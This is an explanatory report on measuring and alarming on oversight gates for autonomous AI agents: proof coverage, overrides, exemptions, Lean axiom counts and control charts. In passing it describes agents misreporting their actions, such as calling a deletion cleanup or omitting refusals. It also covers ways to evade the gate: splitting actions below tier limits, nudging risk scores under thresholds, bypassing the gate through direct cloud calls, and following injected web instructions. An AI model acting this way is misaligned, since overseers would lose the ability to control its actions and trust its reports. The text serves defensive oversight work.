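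*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a design that fills this gap with a signed receipt for each action. The receipt identifies which version of the owner's rules was used to judge the action and includes a *hash* of those rules, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text.

### Why the agent must not write the record

An exception lets an agent finish a task that the gate would otherwise block, so the agent's account of it is poor evidence. The agent might describe the deletion of a production volume as "cleaning up unused storage", or leave out three earlier refusals. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures. Kaul and colleagues trust the agent to carry out its tasks but not to judge whether it is following the rules.

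The same caution applies to people. *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, a NIST control reproduced by CSF Tools, warns that privileged users who are under audit may block the logging or change the records. Tamper-evident logs reveal later changes to a record, but they cannot correct an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

The gate should therefore fill in the facts it can observe: the tool, the arguments, the rule that refused the action, the time and the result. The agent can still give its reasons, which the record should label as the agent's. The approver then adds a separate reason. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its output, which would rule out an engineer whose own deployment is waiting. A small team may have nobody else available at three in the morning. The record should then show that the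 requester and the approver were the same person, so the operator can count how often this happens.

AgentBound's description of an action includes a declared risk category. Whoever declares the category can understate it, so the record also needs the raw tool name and arguments to let someone else work out the tier again.

When logging fails, NIST's options include shutting down part of the system. A milder response at a gate would be to grant no exceptions until logging works again, since an unrecorded override makes later counts wrong.

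### Formulas for the main measures

For a given month, let P be the number of high-consequence actions that ran with a checked proof, X the number that ran under an exemption, and V the number that ran after an override. *Proof coverage* is the share that had a checked proof:

proof coverage = P / (P + X + V)

A measure of protection has to count exempted actions in the denominator but not in the numerator. According to Microsoft's *Azure Policy compliance states*, Azure Policy's compliance percentage counts exempt resources, and those of unknown status, in the numerator along with compliant ones. That may suit a customer who wants to know how many breaches still need attention, but it would be misleading as a measure of protection, because exempting a failing resource raises the score.

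The *override rate* is the share of refusals that somebody reversed. If R is the number of refusals:

override rate = V / R

Mitchell and colleagues also discuss override rates, but they mean how often people overrule an agent, and they treat a fall as a possible warning sign. At a gate, an override means overruling the verifier in the agent's favor, so a rise is the warning sign. As with the reviewers of agents' code, the rate alone does not show whether the approvals were right.

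*Open exemptions* are those in force on the last day of the month. An exemption's age is the time since it was first granted, however often it has been renewed. The operator should report the number of open exemptions, their median age and the age of the oldest. A total alone would hide old exemptions, as it did with Columbia's long-unreviewed waivers.

*Net downward reclassifications* measure movement between tiers. Let D be the number of this month's actions that ran in a lower tier than they would have under the original rules, and U the number that ran in a higher one:

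net downward reclassifications = D − U

The operator should publish the number of actions moved down (D) and the number moved up (U) as well as the difference, because moving 600 dangerous actions down and 600 harmless ones up would leave a difference of zero.

D and U depend on a *reference classification*, a dated, unchanged copy of the tier rules. Each month, the operator runs all executed actions through this old copy, including those that now sit in lower tiers, and counts how many it would have classed as requiring a proof. The second coverage figure uses that count:

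reference coverage = proved actions that the old rules class as high-consequence / all executed actions that the old rules class as high-consequence

AgentBound's receipts are meant to let an outsider replay a decision using the rules in force at the time. A reference classification replays the same action using older rules, which works only if the log includes every fact those rules need. For example, if the old tier depended on whether a volume had a backup elsewhere, the log must record whether one existed when the volume was deleted.

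Tools introduced since the reference date may not appear in the old rules. The operator can put actions taken with these tools in the highest tier or report them separately, but leaving them out would make coverage look better as agents switch to new tools. The operator should also keep the first reference after adopting a newer one. If each year's rules replace the reference, each report will show only the loosening since the previous year, not the cumulative total.

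An action that bypasses the gate appears in none of these figures. At PocketOS, the agent called the cloud provider directly, so a gate's log would have had no entry for the deletion. The denominator should therefore come from the records of the systems where actions take effect, such as the cloud provider's activity log, and be checked against the gate's log.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a gate starts with strict tier rules, which the operator keeps as the reference classification. The table compares the first and twelfth months.

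| | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions run in the high-consequence tier | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| With a checked proof | 1,940 | 1,780 |
| Under an exemption | 40 | 160 |
| After an override | 20 | 60 |
| Refusals | 100 | 120 |
| Override rate | 20% | 50% |
| Actions moved to a lower tier and run without proof | 0 | 600 |
| Proof coverage under current rules | 97% | 89% |
| Proof coverage under the reference classification | 97% | 68% |

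Under the current rules, coverage in month 12 is 1,780 of 2,000, or 89 percent. The old rules would also have required a proof for the 600 reclassified actions, so coverage under them is 1,780 of 2,600, or 68 percent. The calculation assumes that nobody moved actions up a tier and that the agents used no new tools.

By the original standard, the number of high-consequence actions that ran without a proof rose from 60 to 820. Of the 760 extra actions, 600 came from reclassification, 120 from exemptions and 40 from overrides. An operator who tracked only exemptions and overrides would miss nearly four-fifths of the increase.

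Azure Policy counts exempted resources as compliant. If the operator scored these actions the same way, the score would be 99 percent in month 1 and 97 percent in month 12. The same 2,600 actions can therefore yield a score of 97, 89 or 68 percent, so a report that gives a percentage should state how it treats exempted and reclassified actions.

The override rate rose because the gate refused 120 actions instead of 100 and people reversed a much larger share of them. They reversed 60, whereas the old share of 20 percent would have been 24. The rise contributed little to the fall in coverage, but it may be the most urgent figure in the table because each of the 60 actions had been tried and refused.

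The 820 actions were not necessarily dangerous. The company may have moved the 600 down a tier because it now keeps backups elsewhere, and the 60 refusals may have been mistakes. It takes further evidence to decide when such figures should raise an alarm and whether a change was justified. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, warns that even leading indicators of process safety, which are meant to give early notice, do not predict the future.

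### Why a count of exemptions misleads

The 160 exempted actions in month 12 could have run under 100 exemptions or under one. Suppose an operator has 100 exemptions, each for one named staging volume, and replaces them with a single exemption covering all 5,000 volumes in an account. The number of open exemptions falls from 100 to 1, while the number of volumes that agents may delete without a proof rises from 100 to 5,000.

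The last exemption uses a *wildcard*, a symbol, usually an asterisk, that stands for any text. Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, studied wildcards in Azure's access rules, which state what each user or program may do. Azure had 15,481 management actions in June 2025, and a rule consisting of a single asterisk allows all of them. Parisel wrote a program that lists every action a wildcard rule allows. In one example, a rule that allows everything in a directory service except reading and deleting expands to five actions.

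Wildcards in the middle of a name are harder to judge by eye. Parisel searched for the patterns with the widest reach, excluding obvious ones such as an asterisk alone. For about half of Azure's actions, the search found a pattern that matched both the action and others in an unrelated service. Because the search was designed to find the worst patterns, this result shows what a careless or hostile author could write, but not how often administrators write such rules.

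A wildcard rule can also grow when nobody edits it. If Microsoft adds an action whose name fits the pattern, the rule allows it automatically. Parisel notes that Azure's tools give customers little help in detecting this. A gate has the same problem when a tool supplier adds a new command, or when somebody gives a production volume a name that begins with "staging-". Each month, the operator should list everything that each open exemption now covers and compare it with the list from the time of approval.

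### Weighting by traffic and by what a rule allows

One way to correct the count is to weight each exemption by its *traffic*, the number of actions that ran under it. Suppose 101 exemptions were open in month 12, and 100 narrow ones accounted for 10 actions in total while one broad one accounted for the other 150. A team trying to reduce the number of exemptions would close the narrow ones, but the broad one needs attention first because most of the actions ran under it.

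Some cloud providers already supply the data. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends regularly using an AWS tool that shows when each access policy was last used. The tool can also draft a narrower policy from a user's recent activity.

Weighting exemptions by traffic gives an unused exemption a weight of zero, although it may be the most dangerous one. An agent that follows malicious instructions in a web page may try an action that no agent has tried before, so the operator needs to know what unused exemptions would allow.

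Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, measure a policy's permissiveness by counting the requests it allows. Their program translates the policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly those requests. A second program, a *model counter*, then counts the combinations of user, action and resource that make the formula true, without listing them.

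The differences can be enormous. One of their examples, a simplified version of the rule behind a data breach at the bank Capital One, lets a program read any file in Amazon's storage service. With names of up to 20 characters, this rule covers 2.50 × 10³⁶ more possible resources than a rule limited to one storage container, or *bucket*. The one-bucket rule covers 1.05 × 10²⁰ more than a rule that lists two files. A count of exemptions would include each of these three rules as a single entry.

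The same method can compare two versions of a rule. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula in both directions. Applied to exemptions, it becomes:

newly allowed = number of requests that the new version allows and the old one does not

newly blocked = number of requests that the old version allows and the new one does not

The operator needs both figures. Suppose an exemption used to cover 300 staging volumes and now covers 200 of them plus 40 production volumes. The total has fallen from 300 to 240, which looks like a tightening, but the 40 newly allowed volumes are the ones that hold customer data.

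Eiers and colleagues also describe a December 2021 incident in which AWS expanded a policy for its automated support systems and accidentally allowed them to read the contents of customers' stored files. A bot detected the edit and posted it on GitHub, several users objected, and AWS removed the permission. The figures below are for simplified versions of the policy, assuming resource names of up to 100 characters.

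| Version of the policy | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With the mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Figures from Eiers and colleagues show that the file-reading permission raised permissiveness by about a quarter, from 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ to 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵, although their text describes the rise as almost an order of magnitude. The corrected policy still allows vastly more requests than the original, even though it removes the permission that alarmed people. The count depends heavily on how many names an action could apply to and does not measure how much harm the action could do. An operator should therefore count requests separately for each kind of action and list the most dangerous kinds by name.

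These numbers are so large because they include every possible name. Eiers and colleagues point out that a customer can add a list of existing resources, and the program will then count only those. For a gate, "this exemption covers 312 existing volumes, 4 of them in production" is far more useful than a number with 205 zeros. The count of possible names is still worth keeping as a second figure, because it also covers volumes that haven't been created yet.

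The group's open-source tool, *Quacky*, reads the access policies of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, so a gate with its own rule language would need a translator first. A later paper, *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023), describes a program that takes an upper limit on permissiveness and a list of requests that must still work, then tightens the policy until it meets the limit. An operator could use the past month's legitimate traffic as the list, which would combine the two corrections.

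### Counting assumptions inside proofs

Proof coverage counts every accepted proof equally, whatever it assumes. A gate that uses formal proofs should therefore also report how many assumptions and unproved steps those proofs contain. Lean, the language Ciliberto and colleagues use for their gate, makes much of this easy to check.

Someone writing a Lean proof can put `sorry` in place of a step that is not yet proved. Lean then fills the gap with an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's documentation. Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem once Lean has accepted its proof. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, these marks appear even if the theorem relies on another theorem that contains a `sorry`.

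The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists every axiom that the proof uses, including those used by the theorems it depends on. For a complete proof with no special assumptions, it lists at most three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are a standard part of Lean's logic. An added axiom, such as the one stating that backups are on a separate volume, would appear as an extra entry, and an unfinished step would appear as `sorryAx`.

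This gives two measures:

added assumptions per proof = axioms beyond the standard three, summed over all accepted proofs / number of accepted proofs

unproved steps per proof = uses of `sorry` in accepted proofs and the theorems they depend on / number of accepted proofs

The listing shows `sorryAx` only once, however many gaps there are, so the second measure requires searching the source files. That measure should always be zero at a strict gate, because a single gap makes a proof worthless.

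Some verifiers can be set to accept gaps in a proof. Axiom, which runs an online service for checking Lean proofs, lets the caller supply a list named `permitted_sorries`. Theorems on the list may contain a `sorry`, and the service does not report errors or forbidden axioms inside them, although it still checks what they state. This helps someone developing a proof in stages, but at a gate it would be an exemption inside the verifier, and the action would still count as proved. The service also ignores listed names that do not occur in the proof, so a forgotten entry could take effect later if a new theorem had that name. The operator should record the list with every check and count any proof that relies on it as exempted.

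The average number of added assumptions per proof can hide how many proofs depend on the same one. Suppose that 900 of the 1,780 proofs in month 12 add only the axiom about backups and the other 880 add none. The average is about 0.5, which seems low. But if the axiom is false, the 900 proofs no longer support their conclusions, and reference coverage falls from 68 percent to 34 percent (880 of 2,600). The operator should report how many proofs use each added axiom and who vouches for it.

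The number of axioms can also change while the proofs stay the same. Some Lean proofs hand a calculation to compiled code, which is faster but requires trust in the compiler. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a change in February 2026 to how Lean reports this. In its example, the old version listed two extra axioms for a proof and the new version lists one. The new version adds a separate axiom for each such calculation, so a proof with ten of them would go from two extra axioms to ten. The operator should record the Lean version, count these axioms separately from assumptions about the world, and recalculate old figures after an upgrade.

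The operator should also count changes to the specification and the definitions it uses, because a clean axiom listing does not show that the theorem is the right one. For example, instead of adding an axiom that the backups are on a separate volume, an author can prove that the deletion is safe *if* they are. That proof needs no extra axioms, but the assumption is now a condition in the theorem. The gate in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* stops the agent from adding such conditions, but people can still add them to the contract.

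Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean checks them, and the Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with those from an author who may be trying to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends `comparator`, a tool that builds the proof in an isolated environment and checks that it proves a statement that someone trusted wrote separately. At a gate, the verifier should produce the axiom listing this way instead of accepting one from the agent.

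### How the measures can be gamed

Mitchell and colleagues caution that measures of oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to improve it. Every measure above can look better while the gate becomes looser.

Merging exemptions lowers their number, as in the example of the 5,000 volumes. Counting the requests they allow exposes this, but a team can lower that count too, by removing thousands of unused names from the exemption while keeping the few production volumes it cares about. A team can also make an old exemption look new by closing it and opening another with the same scope. To prevent this, the operator should calculate an exemption's age from the first one that covered the same actions.

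The override rate falls if an agent resubmits refused actions. If each of the 120 refused requests in month 12 had been submitted three times, the log would contain 360 refusals, and the same 60 overrides would give a rate of 17 percent instead of 50. The operator should count repeated requests for the same action as one. The rate also falls if a team turns its usual overrides into a standing exemption, because the gate then stops refusing those actions. The number of exempted actions then rises by about as much as the number of overrides falls, so the report should show both numbers together.

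Splitting actions affects coverage in two ways. First, splitting actions that already have proofs raises coverage without reducing the number of unproved actions. If an agent had carried out 200 of the proved actions in month 12 as ten smaller proved actions each, coverage under current rules would have risen from 89 to 94 percent. Second, an agent can avoid a proof by splitting an action until each part falls below the limit for its tier. If payments of 10,000 dollars or more require a proof, an agent can send 50,000 dollars as six payments of about 8,300 dollars without proving anything. To catch both, the operator can add up actions by their effect, such as all payments to one recipient in a day or all deletions from one account, and apply the reference classification to the total.

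An author can easily join ten axioms into one with the word "and", which lowers the count but leaves the proof resting on the same claims. The only sure check is to read the text of each new axiom.

When tiers depend on a risk score, anyone who wants to avoid a proof also has a reason to push the score just below the boundary. Suppose actions are scored from 0 to 100, and those scoring 70 or more need a proof. If people often adjust scores to 68 or 69, scores will bunch just below 70, and a simple test can detect the bunching.

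Let B be the number of actions in a narrow band just below the boundary, such as 65 to 69, and A the number in an equally wide band just above it, 70 to 74. If nobody is adjusting scores, and scores become neither much rarer nor much more common across this short range, B and A should be about equal. The test compares their difference with the amount that chance would produce:

z = (B − A) / √(B + A)

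A z above 2 would arise by chance only about once in forty tests. With 90 actions just below the boundary and 30 just above, z is 60 / √120, or about 5.5, which is very unlikely to be chance. The test requires the scores of all proposed actions, including those the gate refused, because leaving out refused actions would lower the count just above the boundary and make the scores look bunched below it.

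A high z can also have innocent causes. High scores may be rarer than low ones, so the operator should run the same test on months before the boundary existed, or at scores such as 50 and 60, where nothing depends on the result. If the two bands held 66 and 54 actions before the boundary existed, z was only about 1.1, so the later figure stands out. A script that repeats one action fifty times can also distort the test, which assumes independent scores, so repeats should count once. Someone who knows about the test can evade it by aiming for 60 instead of 69, which a chart of all the scores would show better than the two bands do.

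Bunching may reflect a real improvement. Engineers who learn that large deletions need a proof may redesign a job to delete less at a time, which lowers both the score and the risk. To find out, the operator can take a random sample of actions scored just below the boundary and ask someone who does not know the boundary to rescore them from the raw arguments. If most of the new scores are above 70, somebody has been lowering the originals.

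## Setting alarms and telling erosion from justified change

If people reverse 20 of a gate's 100 refusals one month and 25 of 100 the next, the difference may be chance. With a steady override rate of 20 percent, about one month in eight will have 25 or more reversals. An operator who investigates every such rise will soon tire of it, but waiting for an obvious rise may take a year. Statistical process control, a set of methods manufacturers use to detect when a process is going wrong, offers two alarms that suit a gate's monthly figures.

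### A limit on each month's figure

The simpler alarm goes off when one month's rate is further above the baseline than chance would normally put it:

monthly limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the baseline override rate and n is the number of refusals that month. The square root is one *sigma*, which measures how far a month's rate typically differs from the baseline by chance. With a baseline of 20 percent and 100 refusals, sigma is 4 percentage points and the limit is 32 percent. If the true rate stays at 20 percent, the monthly rate exceeds that limit about once in 645 months.

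Suppose the rate then climbs by one point a month, to 21 percent in month 1, 22 percent in month 2 and so on. The average path reaches the limit in month 12 and passes it in month 13. By then, people have reversed 91 more refusals than they would have at the old rate.

Lowering the limit to two sigma, or 28 percent, would catch the average path in month 9 but cause a false alarm about once every 50 months. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide for hospital managers, advises against two-sigma limits because people waste time acting on the false alerts. The limit is higher for a gate with less traffic. With 25 refusals a month, sigma is 8 points and the three-sigma limit is 44 percent.

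### Adding up small excesses

The second alarm is a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which adds up each month's excess over the baseline. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, builds it in two steps. The operator subtracts a small allowance each month, so that chance fluctuations do not pile up. Whenever the sum falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero, so that good months in the past cannot offset a rise that starts now:

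new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this month's rate − baseline − allowance)

The alarm goes off when the sum passes a chosen limit. The allowance should be half the rise that the operator most wants to catch, so an operator looking for a rise of one sigma, or 4 points, would choose 2 points. (The version that Bourazas gives for counts puts it at 1.96.) With an allowance of 2 points and a limit of 20, the same climb looks like this:

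| Month | Override rate | Excess over 20%, minus allowance | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 23% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 24% | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 25% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 26% | 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 27% | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 28% | 6 | 21 |

The sum passes 20 in month 8, after 36 extra overrides instead of 91. An approximation in Bourazas gives an average wait of about 940 months for a false alarm, so the earlier warning does not bring more false alarms.

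A lower limit gains little here. According to the table in Bourazas, lowering it from about 14 points to about 9 catches the average path in month 6 instead of month 7, but false alarms come every 50 months on average instead of every 200.

Actual monthly results vary around the average path, so the gap between the alarms is smaller than that path suggests, with the monthly limit going off in month 13 and the cumulative sum in month 8. A single unlucky month can trip the monthly limit, and there is about an even chance of this happening by month 9. By a rough calculation, the cumulative sum still tends to go off in month 7 or 8, so it detects a steady climb only a month or two earlier.

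The cumulative sum has a much larger advantage when the rate rises slightly and stays there. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the two methods for lasting jumps of different sizes. After a jump of one sigma, here from 20 to 24 percent, the monthly limit takes 44 months on average to raise an alarm and the cumulative sum takes 10. After a jump of three sigma, to 32 percent, the monthly limit is slightly faster, at 2.0 months against 2.6. Both the chapter and Bourazas note that people often use both methods at once.

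The chapter also describes a *head start* for use after a repair. The operator restarts the sum at half its limit instead of at zero, in case the repair did not work. This cuts the average time to detect a one-sigma rise from 10.4 to 6.35 months and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

False alarms can be much more common than these figures suggest. An operator who runs both alarms on ten series, such as one for each team, should expect a false alarm about every three years. The formulas also assume that one month's result does not depend on the last, which is untrue when a long project keeps producing the same refusals. In an example from Bourazas, moderate dependence between neighbouring readings cuts the average wait for a false alarm from 200 readings to 38.

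The baseline can also be wrong. A baseline taken from one month of 100 refusals may easily be 4 points too low. The normal rate then looks like a lasting one-sigma rise, and the cumulative sum triggers a false alarm after about ten months. Twelve months of data reduce the typical error to just over 1 point, but if the approvers were already careless that year, the baseline includes their carelessness.

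### A moving baseline hides the drift

Some operators will want to recompute the baseline every quarter to keep it up to date. On the steady climb, the first quarter averages 22 percent, which becomes the new baseline. The next three months are 24, 25 and 26 percent, 2 to 4 points above it. The following baseline is 25 percent, and the next three months are again 2 to 4 points above. The average path never crosses the monthly limit, which is about 12 points above each new baseline.

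The cumulative sum does little better. It never rises above 3 if the operator restarts it with each new baseline. If the operator carries it over, it does not pass 20 until month 24, when people are reversing 44 percent of refusals. The drift is hard to detect because each quarter's loosened standard becomes the baseline for the next.

A baseline that never changes can also hide a deterioration, because after a real and lasting improvement the old limits are so far from the current rate that worse results can stay inside them. NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend recalculating the limits only if the change is statistically significant, staff can identify the change in the process that caused it, and it has lasted for an appropriate number of readings. They use dice scores to show what happens when an analyst recalculates too early. The new limits are based on only four readings, and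 the chart then marks three later rolls as unusual although the dice have not changed.

Those conditions suit a hospital testing whether a new treatment works, but they are too weak for a gate because erosion can meet all of them. If a new on-call team approves overrides more freely, the rise in overrides is significant, has a known cause and lasts. An operator should therefore also require evidence that the extra overrides were safe before accepting a new baseline. The original baseline can stay on the chart as a second line, just as the reference classification stays in use after the tier rules change. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, the manual for a statistics program, describes an option to enter a fixed baseline instead of estimating one from the plotted data.

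Marking the dates of changes on the chart, as the NHS guide suggests, also helps when looking for the cause of an alarm. When a cumulative sum triggers an alarm, the month after it last stood at zero is an estimate of when the rise began. In the table above, that estimate is month 3, two months after the actual start but close enough to show which new model, tool or team to look at first.

### Finding the cause

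An alarm shows that the rate has probably changed, but not why. Four checks, done in this order, can usually distinguish erosion from a changed workload or false refusals. The first needs only the log, and the later ones take people more time.

**Has the traffic changed?** Suppose that the baseline period had 80 refused deletions, of which people reversed 10 percent, and 20 refused changes to database structure, of which they reversed 60 percent. The overall rate was 20 percent. This month the gate refused 50 of each. The operator can calculate what the rate would be if people treated each kind of action as they did before:

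expected rate = sum, over all kinds of action, of (share of this month's refusals × baseline override rate for that kind)

With the new mix, the expected override rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%. If the actual rate is 35%, the new mix explains the whole rise. If it is 50%, 15 percentage points still need an explanation. A kind of action with no history has no baseline rate, so its overrides go straight to the next check. A changed mix does not prove that the overrides are safe, because reversing 60% of one kind of refusal may have been a mistake from the start.

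To check whether the overridden actions were safe, the operator gives a random sample of overrides to a reviewer who does not know who approved them, when, or what happened afterwards. The sample should also include overrides from the baseline period, so that the operator can compare the results, and refusals that nobody reversed, so that the reviewer cannot assume a colleague approved every action. The reviewer applies criteria written in advance to the facts available when the action ran.

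Samples of this size give only rough estimates. If the reviewer judges 40 of 50 sampled overrides safe, the true share of safe overrides is probably between about 69 and 91 percent. The gate in the earlier worked example had only 60 overrides in month 12, so the reviewer could check them all.

The operator can check whether exempted actions would have passed by replaying them through the verifier afterwards, with more time than a live request allows. In a hypothetical replay of the 160 exempted actions from month 12, the verifier accepts proofs for 110, so those didn't need the exemption. For 8 it finds a *counterexample*, an outcome that the world model allows and the specification forbids. The other 42 have neither an accepted proof nor a counterexample. They may still be safe, and they go to the blind reviewer.

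The replay has to use the state recorded at the time of the action. The operator should run it twice, once with the current world model and once with the one from the reference date, to find actions that pass only because somebody added an assumption after that date.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call *canaries*, in an agent's work to see whether the person overseeing it notices. If the overseer misses one, they can be given a break, different duties or retraining. An operator can use the same method to test whether a gate stops bad actions, by planting a request to the verifier that violates the specification, a bad override request to an approver, and an action that an exemption shouldn't cover, such as deleting a production volume whose name begins with "staging-". The part of the gate that carries out approved actions must recognise and drop each planted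 action, and somebody should test that with a harmless action first.

A few successful tests are weak evidence that the gate works. If it stops all 20 planted actions, it could still be missing up to about 14 percent of such actions. It takes about 60 successes in a row to bring that figure below 5 percent. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results to judge staff. Approvers who expect that will focus on spotting the tests.

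Planted requests to the verifier should run every month, whether or not an alarm has gone off. If somebody weakens the proofs, the gate refuses fewer requests, so people have fewer refusals to override and no alarm on the number of overrides will sound.

| Result | Points to | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate matches the rate expected from the new mix | Changed workload | Set a baseline for each kind of action, and extend the world model and specification to the new kinds |
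| Blind reviewer finds nearly all overrides safe, as in the baseline period | False refusals | Correct the rule or model behind the refusals, and leave the approvers alone |
| Blind reviewer finds more unsafe overrides than before | Erosion among approvers | Require a second approver, reduce the number of requests each person handles, and undo what can be undone |
| Replay produces proofs for exempted actions | Unneeded exemption | Close it and use the proofs |
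| Replay produces counterexamples | Exemption too broad | Suspend it and check the actions that already ran |
| Approver accepts a planted bad action | Erosion among approvers | Give the approver a break or retraining, then test again |
| Verifier accepts a planted bad action | Weakened proofs or a wrong model | Block that kind of action until somebody finds the fault |

Several of these results may appear together. For example, false refusals can cause erosion, because an approver who is right to reverse nine refusals out of ten has little reason to read the tenth.

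### Whether bad overrides lead to harm

No comparable figures exist for proof requirements on agents. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about doses, allergies and dangerous drug combinations. These warnings are advice based on fixed rules, with no proof behind them, and doctors can override them without anyone's approval.

In a 2018 study of six intensive care units at one Boston hospital, Wong and colleagues found that doctors and other prescribers overrode 88.5 percent of alerts. Two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 of those overrides against criteria set in advance and agreed on 92 percent. They found 81.6 percent appropriate.

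Other reviewers then looked for injuries from the drugs without knowing which overrides the pharmacists had approved. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports that they found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The difference barely changed when the researchers adjusted for age, sex and how ill the patient was. All five studies in the review that made this comparison found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

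These figures are fairly weak evidence of harm. Of the 56 injuries, 52 were only possibly due to the drug, and many consisted of an abnormal heart reading. The total fits the two published rates if the researchers counted only cases in which the patient received the drug. On that reading, about 43 of the 56 injuries followed *appropriate* overrides, because those were far more common, so an operator who eliminated every inappropriate override would still see most of the harm.

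The study also compares individual overrides with one another, so it does not show that a rise in a unit's override rate predicts more injuries, as a leading indicator would. The evidence therefore supports tracking the share of overrides that a blind reviewer finds unsafe much more strongly than it supports tracking the override rate, which is easier to collect.

The override rate was sometimes misleading. Prescribers in the Boston units overrode only 2.3 percent of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, by far the lowest rate of any alert type. Yet when the pharmacists examined 21 of these overrides, they judged 18 inappropriate. An alarm based on the override rate would have ranked these alerts as the least worrying.

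An earlier study from the same group shows that the raw number of overrides may reveal little. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary by the US government patient-safety site PSNet, reports that the researchers reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven injuries, which were again more likely after a mistaken override.

### Blaming the verifier or the people

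A high override rate may mean that the verifier is bad and the people reversing its refusals are doing their job. The Boston hospital provides some support for this. In 2015 it replaced its own prescribing software, which staff had tuned over the years to avoid pointless warnings, with a commercial product. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and override rates for certain types also rose significantly. Because the software had changed, a sudden decline in the doctors' care is an unlikely explanation. Alerts about high doses in intensive care had a similar problem. According to PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, reviewers found almost 90 percent of the overrides appropriate, and the researchers concluded that the alerts needed to become more intelligent.

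In other settings, prescribers were more often wrong to override alerts. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2 percent of these warnings, a lower rate than in the Boston units, but reviewers found only 29.4 percent of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, doctors overrode 60 percent of alerts, and reviewers judged 68.2 percent of a sample of overrides appropriate. That sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the appropriate share may be higher among doctors in general.

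The objection is therefore right that the rate alone cannot settle who is at fault, and wrong if it means that a high rate is harmless. Combining the rate with the blind review separates the two causes:

justified overrides = override rate × share judged safe

unjustified overrides = override rate × share judged unsafe

In the Boston units, doctors overrode about 72 percent of alerts with justification and about 16 percent without it. For the kidney alerts, the figures are about 23 and 55 percent. These estimates are rough because neither study drew its sample at random from all overrides. They suggest that careful doctors in Boston would still have overridden most alerts, while careful prescribers in the kidney study would have followed most of theirs.

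At a gate, the first figure measures the verifier's mistakes and the second measures the approvers'. Suppose the reviewer finds 90 percent of overrides safe in both month 1 and month 12 of the worked example. Justified overrides have risen from 18 to 45 percent of refusals, so the verifier accounts for most of the change and needs repair first. But unjustified overrides have also risen, from 2 to 5 percent of refusals (from 2 to 6 actions a month), and a report that gave only the unchanged 90 percent would not show this increase.

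Looking for whoever overrides most does not work well as a way to find the careless people. In the kidney study, a small group of 40 prescribers received almost half the alerts and overrode 90.5 percent of them, but the overrides of frequent overriders were only slightly less appropriate than those of other prescribers. People who use a gate heavily may override it more often because they meet more of its mistakes.

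The other shortcut is to read the reasons people enter. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason, given for a third of the overrides, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended. That reason is a promise, and somebody has to check the patient's record to learn whether the doctor kept it. An engineer who overrides a refusal with "will verify backup afterwards" has made the same kind of promise.

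### Responses fixed in advance

The person who receives an alarm is probably under the same deadlines that led to the overrides, and may find it easiest to explain the alarm away. The operator should therefore decide in advance what happens when each alarm goes off.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, offers a model. It requires makers to write a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the product is safe for a given use. It also requires *safety performance indicators*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that these connect the safety case to data from operation, to detect protections that looked sound during design but may not be working. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses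 the threshold, the claim is false until somebody repairs the system or the argument.

The table gives invented examples, for a gate, of measures that would qualify as alarms. A monthly override rate shown on a dashboard with no threshold or claim attached would not qualify.

| Claim | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| People reverse refusals only for safe actions | Cumulative sum of the override rate passes 20 points | Grant no new exemptions, and begin the four checks within five working days |
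| People reverse refusals only for safe actions | Blind reviewer finds one unsafe override of an irreversible action | Require two approvers for that kind of action |
| Exemptions cover only safe actions | Replay finds one counterexample | Suspend the exemption the same day |
| The verifier refuses actions that violate the specification | It accepts one planted bad action | Block that kind of action until somebody finds the fault |

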